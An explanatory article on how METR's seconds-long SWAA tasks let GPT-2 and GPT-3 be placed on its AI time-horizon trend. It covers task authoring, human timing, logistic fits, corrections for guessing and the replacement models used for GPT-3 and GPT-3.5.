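# Very short tasks as anchors for early language models in time horizon trends

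## What does a time horizon measure, and why do early language models need very short tasks?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models for capabilities that could become dangerous. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks and plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizons grew roughly exponentially from 2019 to 2025. The usual summary of that growth is the doubling time, the period in which the fitted trend doubles.

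The chart begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which could do little more than continue a piece of text. GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3, fail every task in the suites that METR built for modern models. METR could include them on the chart only because it also wrote the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), 66 tasks that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The first years of the trend therefore depend on these very short tasks, and any doubling time that METR computes from 2019 onwards depends on them to some degree.

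### Human time

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of problems of broadly similar difficulty. Early models score near zero on it and later ones score near the maximum, so it separates models only during the few years in between. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that anyone comparing 2017 with 2025 therefore had to judge informally how much harder the newer benchmarks were. METR wanted a single vertical axis for the whole period. Human working time could provide one, since it applies to a three-second question as well as to a day of programming.

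METR measures a task's length by its human time, which for most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. (The geometric mean of 10 and 40 minutes is 20 minutes, the square root of their product, while the ordinary average is 25.) Rein explained that METR chose the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others, and it did not want one slow attempt to dominate the figure.

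METR calls each timed attempt a baseline and the person who makes it a baseliner. The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Like a new hire or a freelance contractor, they know the field but have never seen the particular project, so they take much longer than someone who knows it well. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

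METR's human task times exclude failed attempts. Rein acknowledged to AXRP that a competent person's failure is evidence of difficulty, but thought METR would need many more attempts per task to make use of it. The omission affects long tasks far more than short ones, because only about half of the baselines on the longer suites succeeded (286 of 558), compared with 236 of 249 on SWAA. For 21 of the longer tasks, METR had no baseline to use and relied on researchers' estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that lengthens all horizons by a similar factor shifts the whole trend upwards but has little effect on the doubling time.

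### The tasks

METR's first suite, TH1 of March 2025, combines 170 tasks from three sources.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST | 97 | about 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Repair a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled |

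HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is the main suite and covers by far the widest range. Its easiest tasks include looking up a simple fact in Wikipedia, which takes about a minute. A nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. RE-Bench consists of research problems in machine learning. METR wrote SWAA last, for a reason that follows from how the method works.

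Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. SWAA answers are either right or wrong. Many longer tasks produce a score instead, so METR set a success threshold for each. On HCAST, the threshold was the target score that the baseliners also had to reach. On RE-Bench, it was the average score that people achieved in attempts of seven to nine hours.

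### From results to a horizon

The calculation has two steps. In the first, METR fits a separate S-shaped curve, the logistic fit, to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task's human time, which METR has from the baselines. The other two quantities, h and β, are specific to the model and are fitted to best match its successes and failures. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

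When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the bracket is zero for any β, and σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. This is why h is the 50% time horizon. According to the fitted curve, the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take humans time h.

The slope β determines how quickly predicted success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. With a slope of 2, the rates are 94% and 6%. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1. At these slopes the decline is gradual, so a model with a one-hour horizon still fails a fair number of tasks that take a person ten minutes.

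Only the ratio of t to h matters in this formula, so a step from 3 minutes to 30 counts as much as a step from 30 minutes to five hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption about difficulty on 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so difficulty for models rises much less over the first of those tenfold steps than over the second. METR took the form of its curve from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised examinations. Examiners normally estimate a question's difficulty from candidates' answers, but METR fixes a task's difficulty in advance from the time humans take, which gives the horizon a unit that a layman can understand. Any mismatch between what takes people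 long and what is hard for models therefore carries over into the horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly chance within a task. For example, METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

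### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second step each model becomes a single point, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its horizon on the vertical one. METR draws the best-fitting straight line through the points for the leading models:

log h = a + b·d

where d is the release date, a sets the height of the line and b its steepness. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiples, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The doubling time is log 2 divided by b.

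To estimate how precise the result is, Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled data. Each time they resampled the task families (groups of similar tasks), then the tasks within them, then the individual runs. The horizons of single models varied widely, but they rose and fell together because a sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend line than in the height of any point on it. This argument is strongest for models whose horizons depend on the same tasks. It is weaker for models as far apart as GPT-2 and a 2025 model, because a sample with easier seconds-long tasks has little effect on a horizon measured in hours.

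### Why a model that fails everything has no horizon

The second step requires a horizon estimate for every model, but the first step cannot always produce one. For example, a model might fail all 104 tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench. Under the logistic formula, the probability of failing a task of length t is 1/(1 + (h/t)^β). For any positive slope β, this probability rises towards 1 as the horizon h shrinks. A horizon of ten seconds therefore fits the failures well, one second fits them better, and a tenth of a second fits them better still. No horizon above zero is the best fit, and the model cannot be plotted at zero because the chart uses a logarithmic scale.

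The model's horizon is probably under a minute, where HCAST begins, but that range is too wide for drawing a trend line. It includes both ten seconds and a tenth of a second, which are nearly seven doublings apart. Leaving the model out avoids guessing, but then the trend starts only with the first model that can complete a few HCAST tasks.

The same difficulty exists at the upper end, where a model that completes every task has no finite horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on TH1.1, the larger suite that replaced TH1 in January. Determining the curve requires a mix of successes and failures, so models at the upper end need longer tasks, while GPT-2 needed tasks short enough for it to complete some of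 them.

### Reaching back to 2019

METR's researchers at first had a trend based only on models from 2023 and 2024. They judged it too uncertain to extrapolate, so they wrote SWAA to extend the series back to 2019. A longer series reduces the effect of each point's noise on the estimated doubling time, provided that growth was steady throughout and that the early points measure the same thing as the late ones. For example, if the true doubling time is 207 days, an analyst could estimate it from two models released two years apart. If the later model's measured horizon is too high or too low by a factor of two, the estimate becomes 161 or 289 days. With six years between the models, the same error gives 189 or 229 days.

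With SWAA in the suite, GPT-2 received a horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. That is an increase of about 3,300 times, or nearly twelve doublings. Almost five of those doublings lie below one minute, where HCAST has no tasks, so METR could observe a large part of the growth on the 2025 chart only through SWAA.

Kwa and colleagues' main estimate in 2025 was that time horizons double every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year. They already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, because o3 lay clearly above the long-run trend line, but they put little confidence in a trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, which rested on seven leading models. METR's current estimate, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),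 is a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

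## What are the seconds-long tasks, and how were people timed on them?

Long software tasks contain many small steps, such as picking the right file to open or supplying the next word in a line of code. SWAA consists of 66 steps of this kind, which METR turned into separate questions. Kwa and colleagues divide them into five families.

| Family | Format | What the person or model has to do |
|---|---|---|
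| File selection | Multiple choice | Pick the file that has a certain property, or the one to read in a given situation |
| Alert triage | Multiple choice | Decide which team at a company should investigate an alert |
| Request routing | Multiple choice | Decide which action a request calls for |
| Code completion | Fill-in | Supply a single missing word of code |
| Arithmetic | Fill-in | Solve a simple sum, either on its own or in a word problem about software |

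One file-selection question in the paper is which of four files most likely contains a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. A programmer sees the answer almost at once, because "credentials" is the usual word for login details.

The fill-in tasks have no answer options. In a made-up example, a code-completion task might show the line "for i in ___(10):", where the missing word is "range", the Python function that counts through a series of numbers. An arithmetic task might be to work out how many requests a server handles in five seconds at 12 a second.

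All five families suit a model that can only continue text, since every answer is an option, a word or a number. HCAST tasks, by contrast, require a model to work at a command line, run programs and react to the results. Kwa and colleagues write that tasks that take under a minute test knowledge a professional needs, but not agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through a series of actions.

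### Why METR did not use an existing benchmark

Easy tests for language models existed long before SWAA. In LAMBADA, from 2016, the model has to guess the last word of a passage, which requires using the whole passage. GSM8K contains several thousand primary-school math word problems. METR could have timed people on a sample from either and run GPT-2 on the same questions.

Kwa and colleagues wrote new tasks because these benchmarks test skills with no direct application to software engineering. They wanted steps that occur both in an engineer's work and inside the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. This overlap matters because the early and late points on the chart have to measure a similar ability. METR (2026), in a note by one of the paper's main authors, reports that horizons on visual computer use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. If the early points came from one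 domain and the late points from another, a gap of that size could badly distort the doubling time.

SWAA only partly meets this aim. Programmers routinely choose files and complete code, but alert triage and request routing are closer to the work of a dispatcher in a technical company. The arithmetic family overlaps with GSM8K, and some of its problems are plain sums that don't involve software.

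METR also gave up some quality by writing its own tasks. The note rates SWAA below GSM8K and some other easy benchmarks, but considers this acceptable because the trend changes little whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. A rough measurement is therefore enough if the tasks are not heavily biased, which makes how METR chose the questions more important to the case for SWAA than how polished each question is.

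### Writing and filtering

The most obvious source of bias would be choosing questions after seeing how models answer them. Some benchmark makers do this on purpose. Kwa and colleagues mention HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers removed questions that the best models of the day could answer. This helps make a test hard, but it would invalidate a measurement of GPT-2. METR could have lengthened GPT-2's horizon by keeping the questions the model got right, or shortened or eliminated the horizon by keeping those the model got wrong.

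To avoid this, METR wrote 71 draft tasks without running any model on them, and developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks. The prompt is few-shot, meaning it gives several solved examples before the question so that the model can pick up the pattern. Early models need these examples because they were not trained to follow instructions. Their scores can depend heavily on which examples are chosen and how they are laid out. If METR had adjusted the prompt until GPT-2 did well on the SWAA tasks themselves, the score would have reflected those adjustments as well as GPT-2's ability.

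METR then removed five drafts that more than one baseliner had failed, which left 66. Because this filter uses only people's answers, it does not favour any particular model. It removes questions with a wrong answer key and questions that competent people read in different ways. The filter is fairly loose, though. If a multiple-choice question is so ambiguous that half of all professionals would get it wrong, there is still a 31% chance that at most one of four baseliners fails it and the question stays in.

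One of the paper's authors has since said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote many of the tasks, and listed this among SWAA's problems. The blinding still holds, since the authors had no scores to go by. But because a language model wrote them, the alerts and requests in these tasks are probably more conventional than the messages engineers really receive, and conventional text is easier for another language model to predict. The tasks could therefore be somewhat easier for models than an engineer's own examples would have been, while taking people just as long.

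Outsiders have little chance to check this. All 66 tasks remain in TH1.1, and in a March 2026 analysis METR counted only one of them as public, compared with 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. METR keeps tasks private so that developers do not train models on them, deliberately or by accident. This protects the scores of newer models but was unnecessary for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because OpenAI had trained both years before SWAA existed. It also prevents people outside METR from going through the questions that determine the early models' scores.

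### Timing people to the second

For HCAST, METR hired outside contractors, who worked in the same software environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and voices. According to Kwa and colleagues, this set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each measurement. Ten extra seconds are negligible on a one-hour task, but they would make a two-second task appear to take 12 seconds, six times its true length. SWAA tasks, which take 1 to 30 seconds, would be measured at 11 to 40 seconds, so a thirtyfold difference in length would appear less than fourfold.

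METR therefore built a web app for SWAA and used its own employees with relevant expertise as baseliners. The clock starts after a baseliner has read the general instructions and stops when they choose a response. The recorded time includes reading and answering the question, but not learning how the test works or getting to know a project.

On a multiple-choice task, the baseliner may choose only once. Without that limit, someone could click through four options in a second or two and register a very fast success. A lucky first guess can still produce a very fast success, but a wrong guess counts as a failure, and the human time excludes failures. On a fill-in task, the baseliner may keep trying until the answer is right, or skip the task. Random guessing is hardly a problem there, but the recorded time can include mistakes and corrections. The filter for bad tasks is also weaker on fill-in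 tasks, because a baseliner can fail one only by skipping it.

METR collected four baselines for each multiple-choice task and three for each fill-in task, 249 in total. If all 249 belong to the final 66 tasks, then 51 tasks are multiple-choice and 15 are fill-in. Because METR removed every task with more than one failure, the 13 failed baselines must then be on 13 different tasks, so a qualified METR employee gave a wrong answer or gave up on about one task in five. If the total also includes the five rejected drafts, the 71 drafts split almost evenly between the formats, and at least ten of the failures were on the rejected drafts, which would imply a cleaner final set of questions.

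Using only three or four people matters less for these short tasks than it would for long ones. METR estimated that on the longer tasks about 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of three of the true length. If people varied as much on SWAA, the average of four baselines would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, and these errors would partly cancel across the suite. People probably vary less on SWAA, because a competent reader is unlikely to take ten minutes on a three-second question. METR's analysis treated the SWAA times as free of noise, partly because they were measured differently and partly because they have almost no effect on the horizons of recent models. The second reason does not apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons depend directly on these times.

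Averaging would not remove a bias that all the baseliners share. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the HCAST baselines because METR recruited a small pool of people, mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and paid them by the hour. The SWAA pool is even narrower, consisting of METR's own employees. People who work on such tests every day may recognise the format and answer faster than other engineers would. But METR's employees had little reason to draw out a question that lasts a few seconds, and Witkin grants that the times for very short tasks are presumably more stable. Who the baseliners were therefore matters more for tasks of several hours, where expertise can save much of the work.

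### What blind authoring leaves open

Blind authoring prevents METR from picking individual questions to suit a result, but the question writers could still know what the models were capable of. Kwa and colleagues state that they concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. By then these models had been public for years, and any researcher in the field had a good idea of what they could do. By contrast, METR says benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two.

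Measuring GPT-2 required tasks this short, but many different kinds of task take only a few seconds. In that time, a developer can also spot an unclosed bracket, read the line number off an error message, count the entries in a short list, or see that two file paths differ by one letter. Early language models may be much worse at counting or comparing letters than at recognising that a file called "credentials" holds passwords. If so, a suite with more counting and letter-comparison tasks would give GPT-2 a shorter horizon, even if its tasks were written just as blindly and took baseliners just as long.

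This is a concern because the SWAA tasks come from only five families, whereas the HCAST tasks in METR's first suite come from 46. Even with the larger collection, the choice of tasks affected the results. When METR (2026) revised the suite for TH1.1, adding 73 HCAST tasks, removing 15 tasks and updating 53, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed these drops mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It acknowledged that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, as a natural result of choosing tasks without rigid criteria. Kwa and colleagues also chose the five SWAA families without rigid criteria, aiming only to represent common steps in software work.

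One of the paper's authors considers it unlikely that another benchmark would give GPT-2 and GPT-3 horizons ten times longer or shorter. This is an informed judgement, but the published confidence intervals cannot confirm it. METR's resampling may draw alert triage twice and arithmetic not at all, which gives some idea of how much the five families differ. But because it draws only from existing families, the intervals leave out the uncertainty about which kinds of seconds-long work METR might have chosen instead.

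## How do GPT-2 and GPT-3 come out with horizons of a few seconds?

GPT-2 answers about 40% of the SWAA questions correctly. Rein told AXRP that it gets the question about the password file right, and would bet that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could too. METR tested no models older than GPT-2. Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 succeeded at any of the longer tasks in METR's data. Each model's horizon comes from fitting a single curve to its mixed results on SWAA and zeros on everything else.

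The success rates in the table are the averages that Kwa and colleagues report. The horizons are METR's TH1 values, which the teaching page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces to one decimal place.

| Model | Date on the chart | SWAA | HCAST | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 40% | not run, counted as 0% | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 95% | 1% | 36.3 seconds |
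| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes |

METR did not remeasure the three early models on its newer suite, TH1.1, because that would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The updated trend therefore still includes their old values. METR did remeasure GPT-4, and its horizon fell from 5.4 minutes (interval 2.5 to 10.3) to 3.5 minutes (interval 1.6 to 6.9). GPT-4's horizon was nine times GPT-3.5's on the old figures and is about six times on the new ones, but the newer comparison uses results from two different suites.

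### The curve for a two-second horizon

Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 seconds, slightly below GPT-2's, and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. (In natural logarithms this is a slope of about 0.87, which is typical of METR's models.) The logistic formula then needs only the number of doublings between 2 seconds and the length of the task:

p = σ(−0.6 × doublings)

An eight-second task is two doublings longer than a two-second task, so p = σ(−1.2) = 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%. A one-minute task is 4.9 doublings longer than a two-second task, so p is 5%.

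| Human time | Doublings from 2 seconds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | −1 | 65% |
| 2 seconds | 0 | 50% |
| 8 seconds | 2 | 23% |
| 1 minute | 4.9 | 5% |
| 4 minutes | 6.9 | 1.6% |
| 8 hours | 13.8 | 0.03% |

METR estimates the curve from the models' results. Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds. With a slope of 0.6, a model with GPT-2's horizon has a 39% chance of succeeding at a four-second task, and a model with GPT-3's horizon has a 67% chance. These figures are close to the two models' overall SWAA scores of 40% and 65%. A model that gets about half of such tasks right should therefore have a horizon of roughly a few seconds.

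The slope of 0.6 is also close to what METR's figures imply for GPT-3. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope in natural-log units. METR puts GPT-3's horizon at 8.9 seconds at 50% and about 2 seconds at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.64 per doubling. For GPT-2, a slope of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of half a second. No SWAA task is that short, and nobody could read and answer a question in that time, so GPT-2's 80% figure is an extrapolation.

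With only 66 questions, the scores also depend on which ones METR happened to write. If they were a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, the 95% interval around GPT-2's score would run from 28% to 52%. At a slope of 0.6, that corresponds to a horizon between 1.3 and 4.2 seconds. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives 5 to 17 seconds. The real uncertainty is larger, because the questions come from only five families and questions within a family resemble each other. There is still little doubt that GPT-3 is the better model, since it got about 16 more questions right on the same test.

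The early models' horizons may also be slightly too low because of a mistake in METR's fit. Until March 2026, the calculation included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. A flatter curve has to cross the 50% line at a shorter task length to match a weak model's failures on long tasks. METR found that the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and that it affected strong models more. The values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 date from before the correction.

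### How METR ran the models

METR normally connects a model to an agent program, or scaffold, that lets it act on a computer. For most models in the 2025 paper, METR used a basic scaffold called Modular. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in Python or at the command line, and the model sees the output before writing the next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit.

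For SWAA, METR used a simple prompt, which Kwa and colleagues describe as the one exception to their rule of using the same agent programs throughout. The exception is sensible because a single-step question does not require any commands. It also let METR test GPT-2, which cannot work with the agent program.

A model that only continues text can still answer a multiple-choice question, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A tester can show GPT-2 some solved examples and a new question, compare the probabilities it assigns to the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and take the most probable one as its choice. Rein told AXRP that this would be a reasonable method, but could not remember whether METR had used it. The tester could instead let the model write its answer, as it presumably must on fill-in questions. Comparing probabilities does not work for longer tasks, because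 there is no short list of answers to compare and each command depends on the result of the last.

METR never ran GPT-2 on HCAST or RE-Bench because the model can take in only 1,024 tokens at once, roughly 750 words, which is too little for the agent program. METR instead entered a score of zero for all 104 tasks in the two suites. Kwa and colleagues consider this reasonable because GPT-3, a far more capable model, actually scored zero on them. They add that removing GPT-2's zeros has a negligible effect on their results.

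The zeros hardly change the curve, partly because a curve with a two-second horizon already predicts them. Even if all 104 tasks took only four minutes, it would predict fewer than two successes, and most of the tasks are much longer.

The zeros on longer tasks would have more influence if GPT-2's SWAA results suggested a very flat curve. For example, a curve with a slope of 0.2 that passes through 40% at four seconds has a horizon of one second, but it also predicts 17% success on four-minute tasks and 5% on eight-hour tasks. A hundred zeros on longer tasks would be inconsistent with those predictions and would make the fitted slope steeper. A curve through the same point with a slope of 0.6 has a horizon of 2.5 seconds. Since METR found a negligible effect, either the SWAA results already imply a fairly steep slope, or the change in GPT-2's horizon is too small to affect the trend.

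*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong without SWAA. It repeats METR's analysis using only the HCAST tasks that METR had classed as fully private, on which GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had no successes. When abstractapplic ignored a stream of software warnings and fitted the trend, it showed AI completing month-long tasks by mid-2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about nine minutes. The sensible remedy, which abstractapplic adopted, was to leave the three models out.

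GPT-3's zeros on HCAST are actual results, but some may reflect trouble with the agent program rather than the tasks. The program accepts commands only in a special format with angle brackets. In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, the program reminded GPT-3 of the format, and GPT-3 responded with several lines that looked like ordinary typed commands, none in the required format. METR also did little to help the older models perform well. It spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but ran all other models with at most minor changes to the same set-up.

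If the program had accepted badly formatted commands, GPT-3 might have managed a few of the shortest HCAST tasks, such as looking up a fact in Wikipedia. This would probably not have changed its horizon much. With an 8.9-second horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve already predicts 16% success at one minute and 5% at four minutes, so a few successes at those lengths would fit it at least as well as none. A larger number would raise the horizon, but the badly formatted commands give no reason to think that GPT-3 could have done the harder work in most HCAST tasks.

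### Models that stand in for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

GPT-2 is still available in its original form because OpenAI published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI kept GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its own servers and has since withdrawn the original versions, so METR tested the closest models OpenAI still offered. Its "GPT-3" is davinci-002, and its "GPT-3.5" is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which replaces two retired models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002.

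METR plots these replacements at the release dates of the originals. For GPT-3, this moves the point back more than three years, from August 2023, when OpenAI released davinci-002, to May 2020, when it announced GPT-3. At its own release date, davinci-002 would appear five months after GPT-4 with a horizon of nine seconds, as a cheap, outdated model that would not belong in a trend of leading models. At the earlier date, it represents what the best language model of 2020 could do, provided the two models are about equally capable.

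Kwa and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that OpenAI advertises the replacements as equivalent in performance. This is reasonable support, because customers who had built products on the old models would have noticed a large drop in quality, but they would have been less likely to complain about an improvement. If OpenAI used better training data or methods in 2023 than in 2020, the replacement could be better than the original at choosing files or completing code, in which case GPT-3's true horizon would be shorter than 8.9 seconds. METR cannot check this because the original is no longer available.

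But a moderate difference in ability would not change the horizon from seconds to minutes. If the original GPT-3 had scored 55% on SWAA instead of 65%, its horizon at a slope of 0.6 would be about 5.5 seconds. Even if it had only matched GPT-2, its horizon would be 2.4 seconds.

### The effect of guessing

Many SWAA questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of them right. Exams have the same problem, and item response theory has a version of the logistic curve with an extra term for guessing, but METR left this term out. Kwa and colleagues note that the chance of guessing correctly is effectively zero for most of their tasks, but acknowledge that it is 25% for some SWAA tasks.

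With guessing included, the formula for a four-option question is:

p = 0.25 + 0.75σ(β(log h − log t))

The σ term is now the probability that the model can answer correctly without guessing. When it guesses, it is right one time in four. For the model with a two-second horizon, this raises predicted success on an eight-second question from 23% to 42%. On very long questions, predicted success approaches 25% instead of zero.

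The correction for guessing shortens the horizon that a given score implies. Suppose a model gets 50% of the four-option questions of a certain length right. Under METR's formula, that length is its horizon. With the correction, 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.75σ, so σ, the share of answers the model knows, is only 1/3. Its horizon is the length at which it knows half the answers, which must be shorter.

The size of the difference depends on the slope. The function σ(x) equals 1/3 when x is −ln 2, or −0.69. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the questions are 0.69/0.6 = 1.16 doublings longer than the true horizon, a factor of about 2.2. This factor reduces GPT-2's horizon from 2.4 to 1.1 seconds and GPT-3's from 8.9 to 4 seconds.

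This calculation treats every question as multiple-choice and matches the two formulas at a score of 50%. Using the models' actual scores and the mix of formats is more realistic. If 51 of the 66 questions are multiple-choice, as METR's baseline counts suggest, pure guessing would score 19%. GPT-2's score of 40% then implies that it answered about 26% of the questions correctly without guessing, and GPT-3's 65% implies about 57%. At the same slope, GPT-2's horizon again falls to about 1.1 seconds, but GPT-3's falls only to about 6 seconds, because lucky guesses make up a smaller share of its score.

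The correction for GPT-2 could be smaller still if METR let it write its own answers. A weak model does not always name one of the options, and an invalid answer counts as a failure, so a model with no relevant knowledge would score below 25% on the multiple-choice questions. More of GPT-2's correct answers would then reflect knowledge.

Kwa and colleagues say that not accounting for guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change the paper's results. Guessing has little effect on later models. If every question had four options, GPT-3.5 would need to know about 93% of the answers to score 95%, so guessing would add less than two percentage points. For GPT-4 and its successors, the curve crosses 50% among the HCAST tasks, which are not multiple choice.

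A factor of two is a large error in GPT-2's horizon, but it is only one of the nearly twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3. METR also expects the trend to change little if GPT-2's horizon is anywhere from half a second to three seconds, a range that includes a corrected value of 1.1 seconds.

### Why SWAA stops separating models after GPT-3.5

SWAA scores clearly separate the three early models, rising from 40% for GPT-2 to 65% for GPT-3 and 95% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 fails only about three of the 66 questions, which leaves almost no room for improvement. GPT-4 fails one or two, and every later model for which Kwa and colleagues report a SWAA score gets between 97% and 100%. Over the same period, HCAST scores rise from 1% for GPT-3.5 to 65% for o3.

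The small remaining differences on SWAA do not show which model is better. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 97% on SWAA, one point below the original March version, but it scores 30% on HCAST, compared with 23% for the original. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scores 100% on SWAA and 23% on HCAST. A gap of one to three points on SWAA is one or two questions, which ambiguous wording could easily explain.

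For later models, SWAA mainly fixes the left end of the curve, where success should be almost certain. With a horizon of 5.4 minutes and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts 98% on a four-second question, which matches GPT-4's average. Stronger models should make even fewer mistakes, so each failure on an easy task affects their fit disproportionately. METR notes that a score of 90% on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% can make the fitted slope substantially flatter. A few faulty questions in SWAA would therefore matter little for GPT-2, which fails most of the suite anyway, but could distort the curves of much better models.

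GPT-3.5 has a different problem, because SWAA is too easy for it and HCAST is too hard. Its horizon of 36 seconds is just above the longest SWAA tasks, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits their ability to measure horizons in between. GPT-3.5's few successes on HCAST offer little help, since they amount to about 1% of its runs. As abstractapplic found, none were on fully private tasks, so some of the problems or solutions may have been in its training data.

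The horizon of GPT-3.5 therefore depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. If predicted success is 95% at four seconds, it falls to 50% at 16 seconds with a slope of 1.5 per doubling, but at about one minute with a slope of 0.75. The steeper curve predicts almost no success on four-minute tasks, and the flatter one predicts 18%, so the low HCAST score is some evidence against the flatter curve. But most HCAST tasks are much longer than four minutes, and both curves predict that GPT-3.5 will nearly always fail those. To determine its horizon more precisely, METR would need more tasks that take people between 15 seconds and four minutes.

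## Are seconds on the short tasks comparable with minutes on the longer ones?

METR's chart puts GPT-2's 2.4 seconds and o3's 110 minutes on a single axis. Comparing them assumes that the human times include the same activities at every task length, and that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by about the same amount, whether from two seconds to four or from two hours to four. Both assumptions are weakest at around one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins, because the two sets of tasks differ in much more than length.

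| | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Give a single answer | Work at a command line, usually in many steps |
| Baseliners | METR employees | Outside contractors, with bonuses for success and speed |
| Clock | Leaves out the general instructions | Includes reading the instructions and learning how to submit |
| Set-up for models | Simple prompt with solved examples | Agent program with tools |
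| Typical length | 2 to 15 seconds | More than 4 minutes |

### What the clocks count

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute HCAST task could therefore contain anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half minutes of actual work.

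HCAST times also include some background work that SWAA times leave out. HCAST tasks require little background, but the contractors still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic).

A small check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, suggests that getting oriented takes up a much larger share of a short job than of a long one. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR gave four of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes to contractors without that familiarity. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, whereas METR had converted the annotators' rating to 3.9 minutes. On two repairs rated at one to four hours, the contractors averaged 132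 minutes, close to the converted figure of 120. The contractors therefore took about eight times the converted figure on the short repairs and 1.1 times on the long ones, which is a large difference, although six repairs are too few to give a reliable ratio.

In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR calls consistency the most important requirement for human times and estimates that other reasonable timing conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. METR had to time SWAA differently, so the convention changes between SWAA and the suite of longer tasks.

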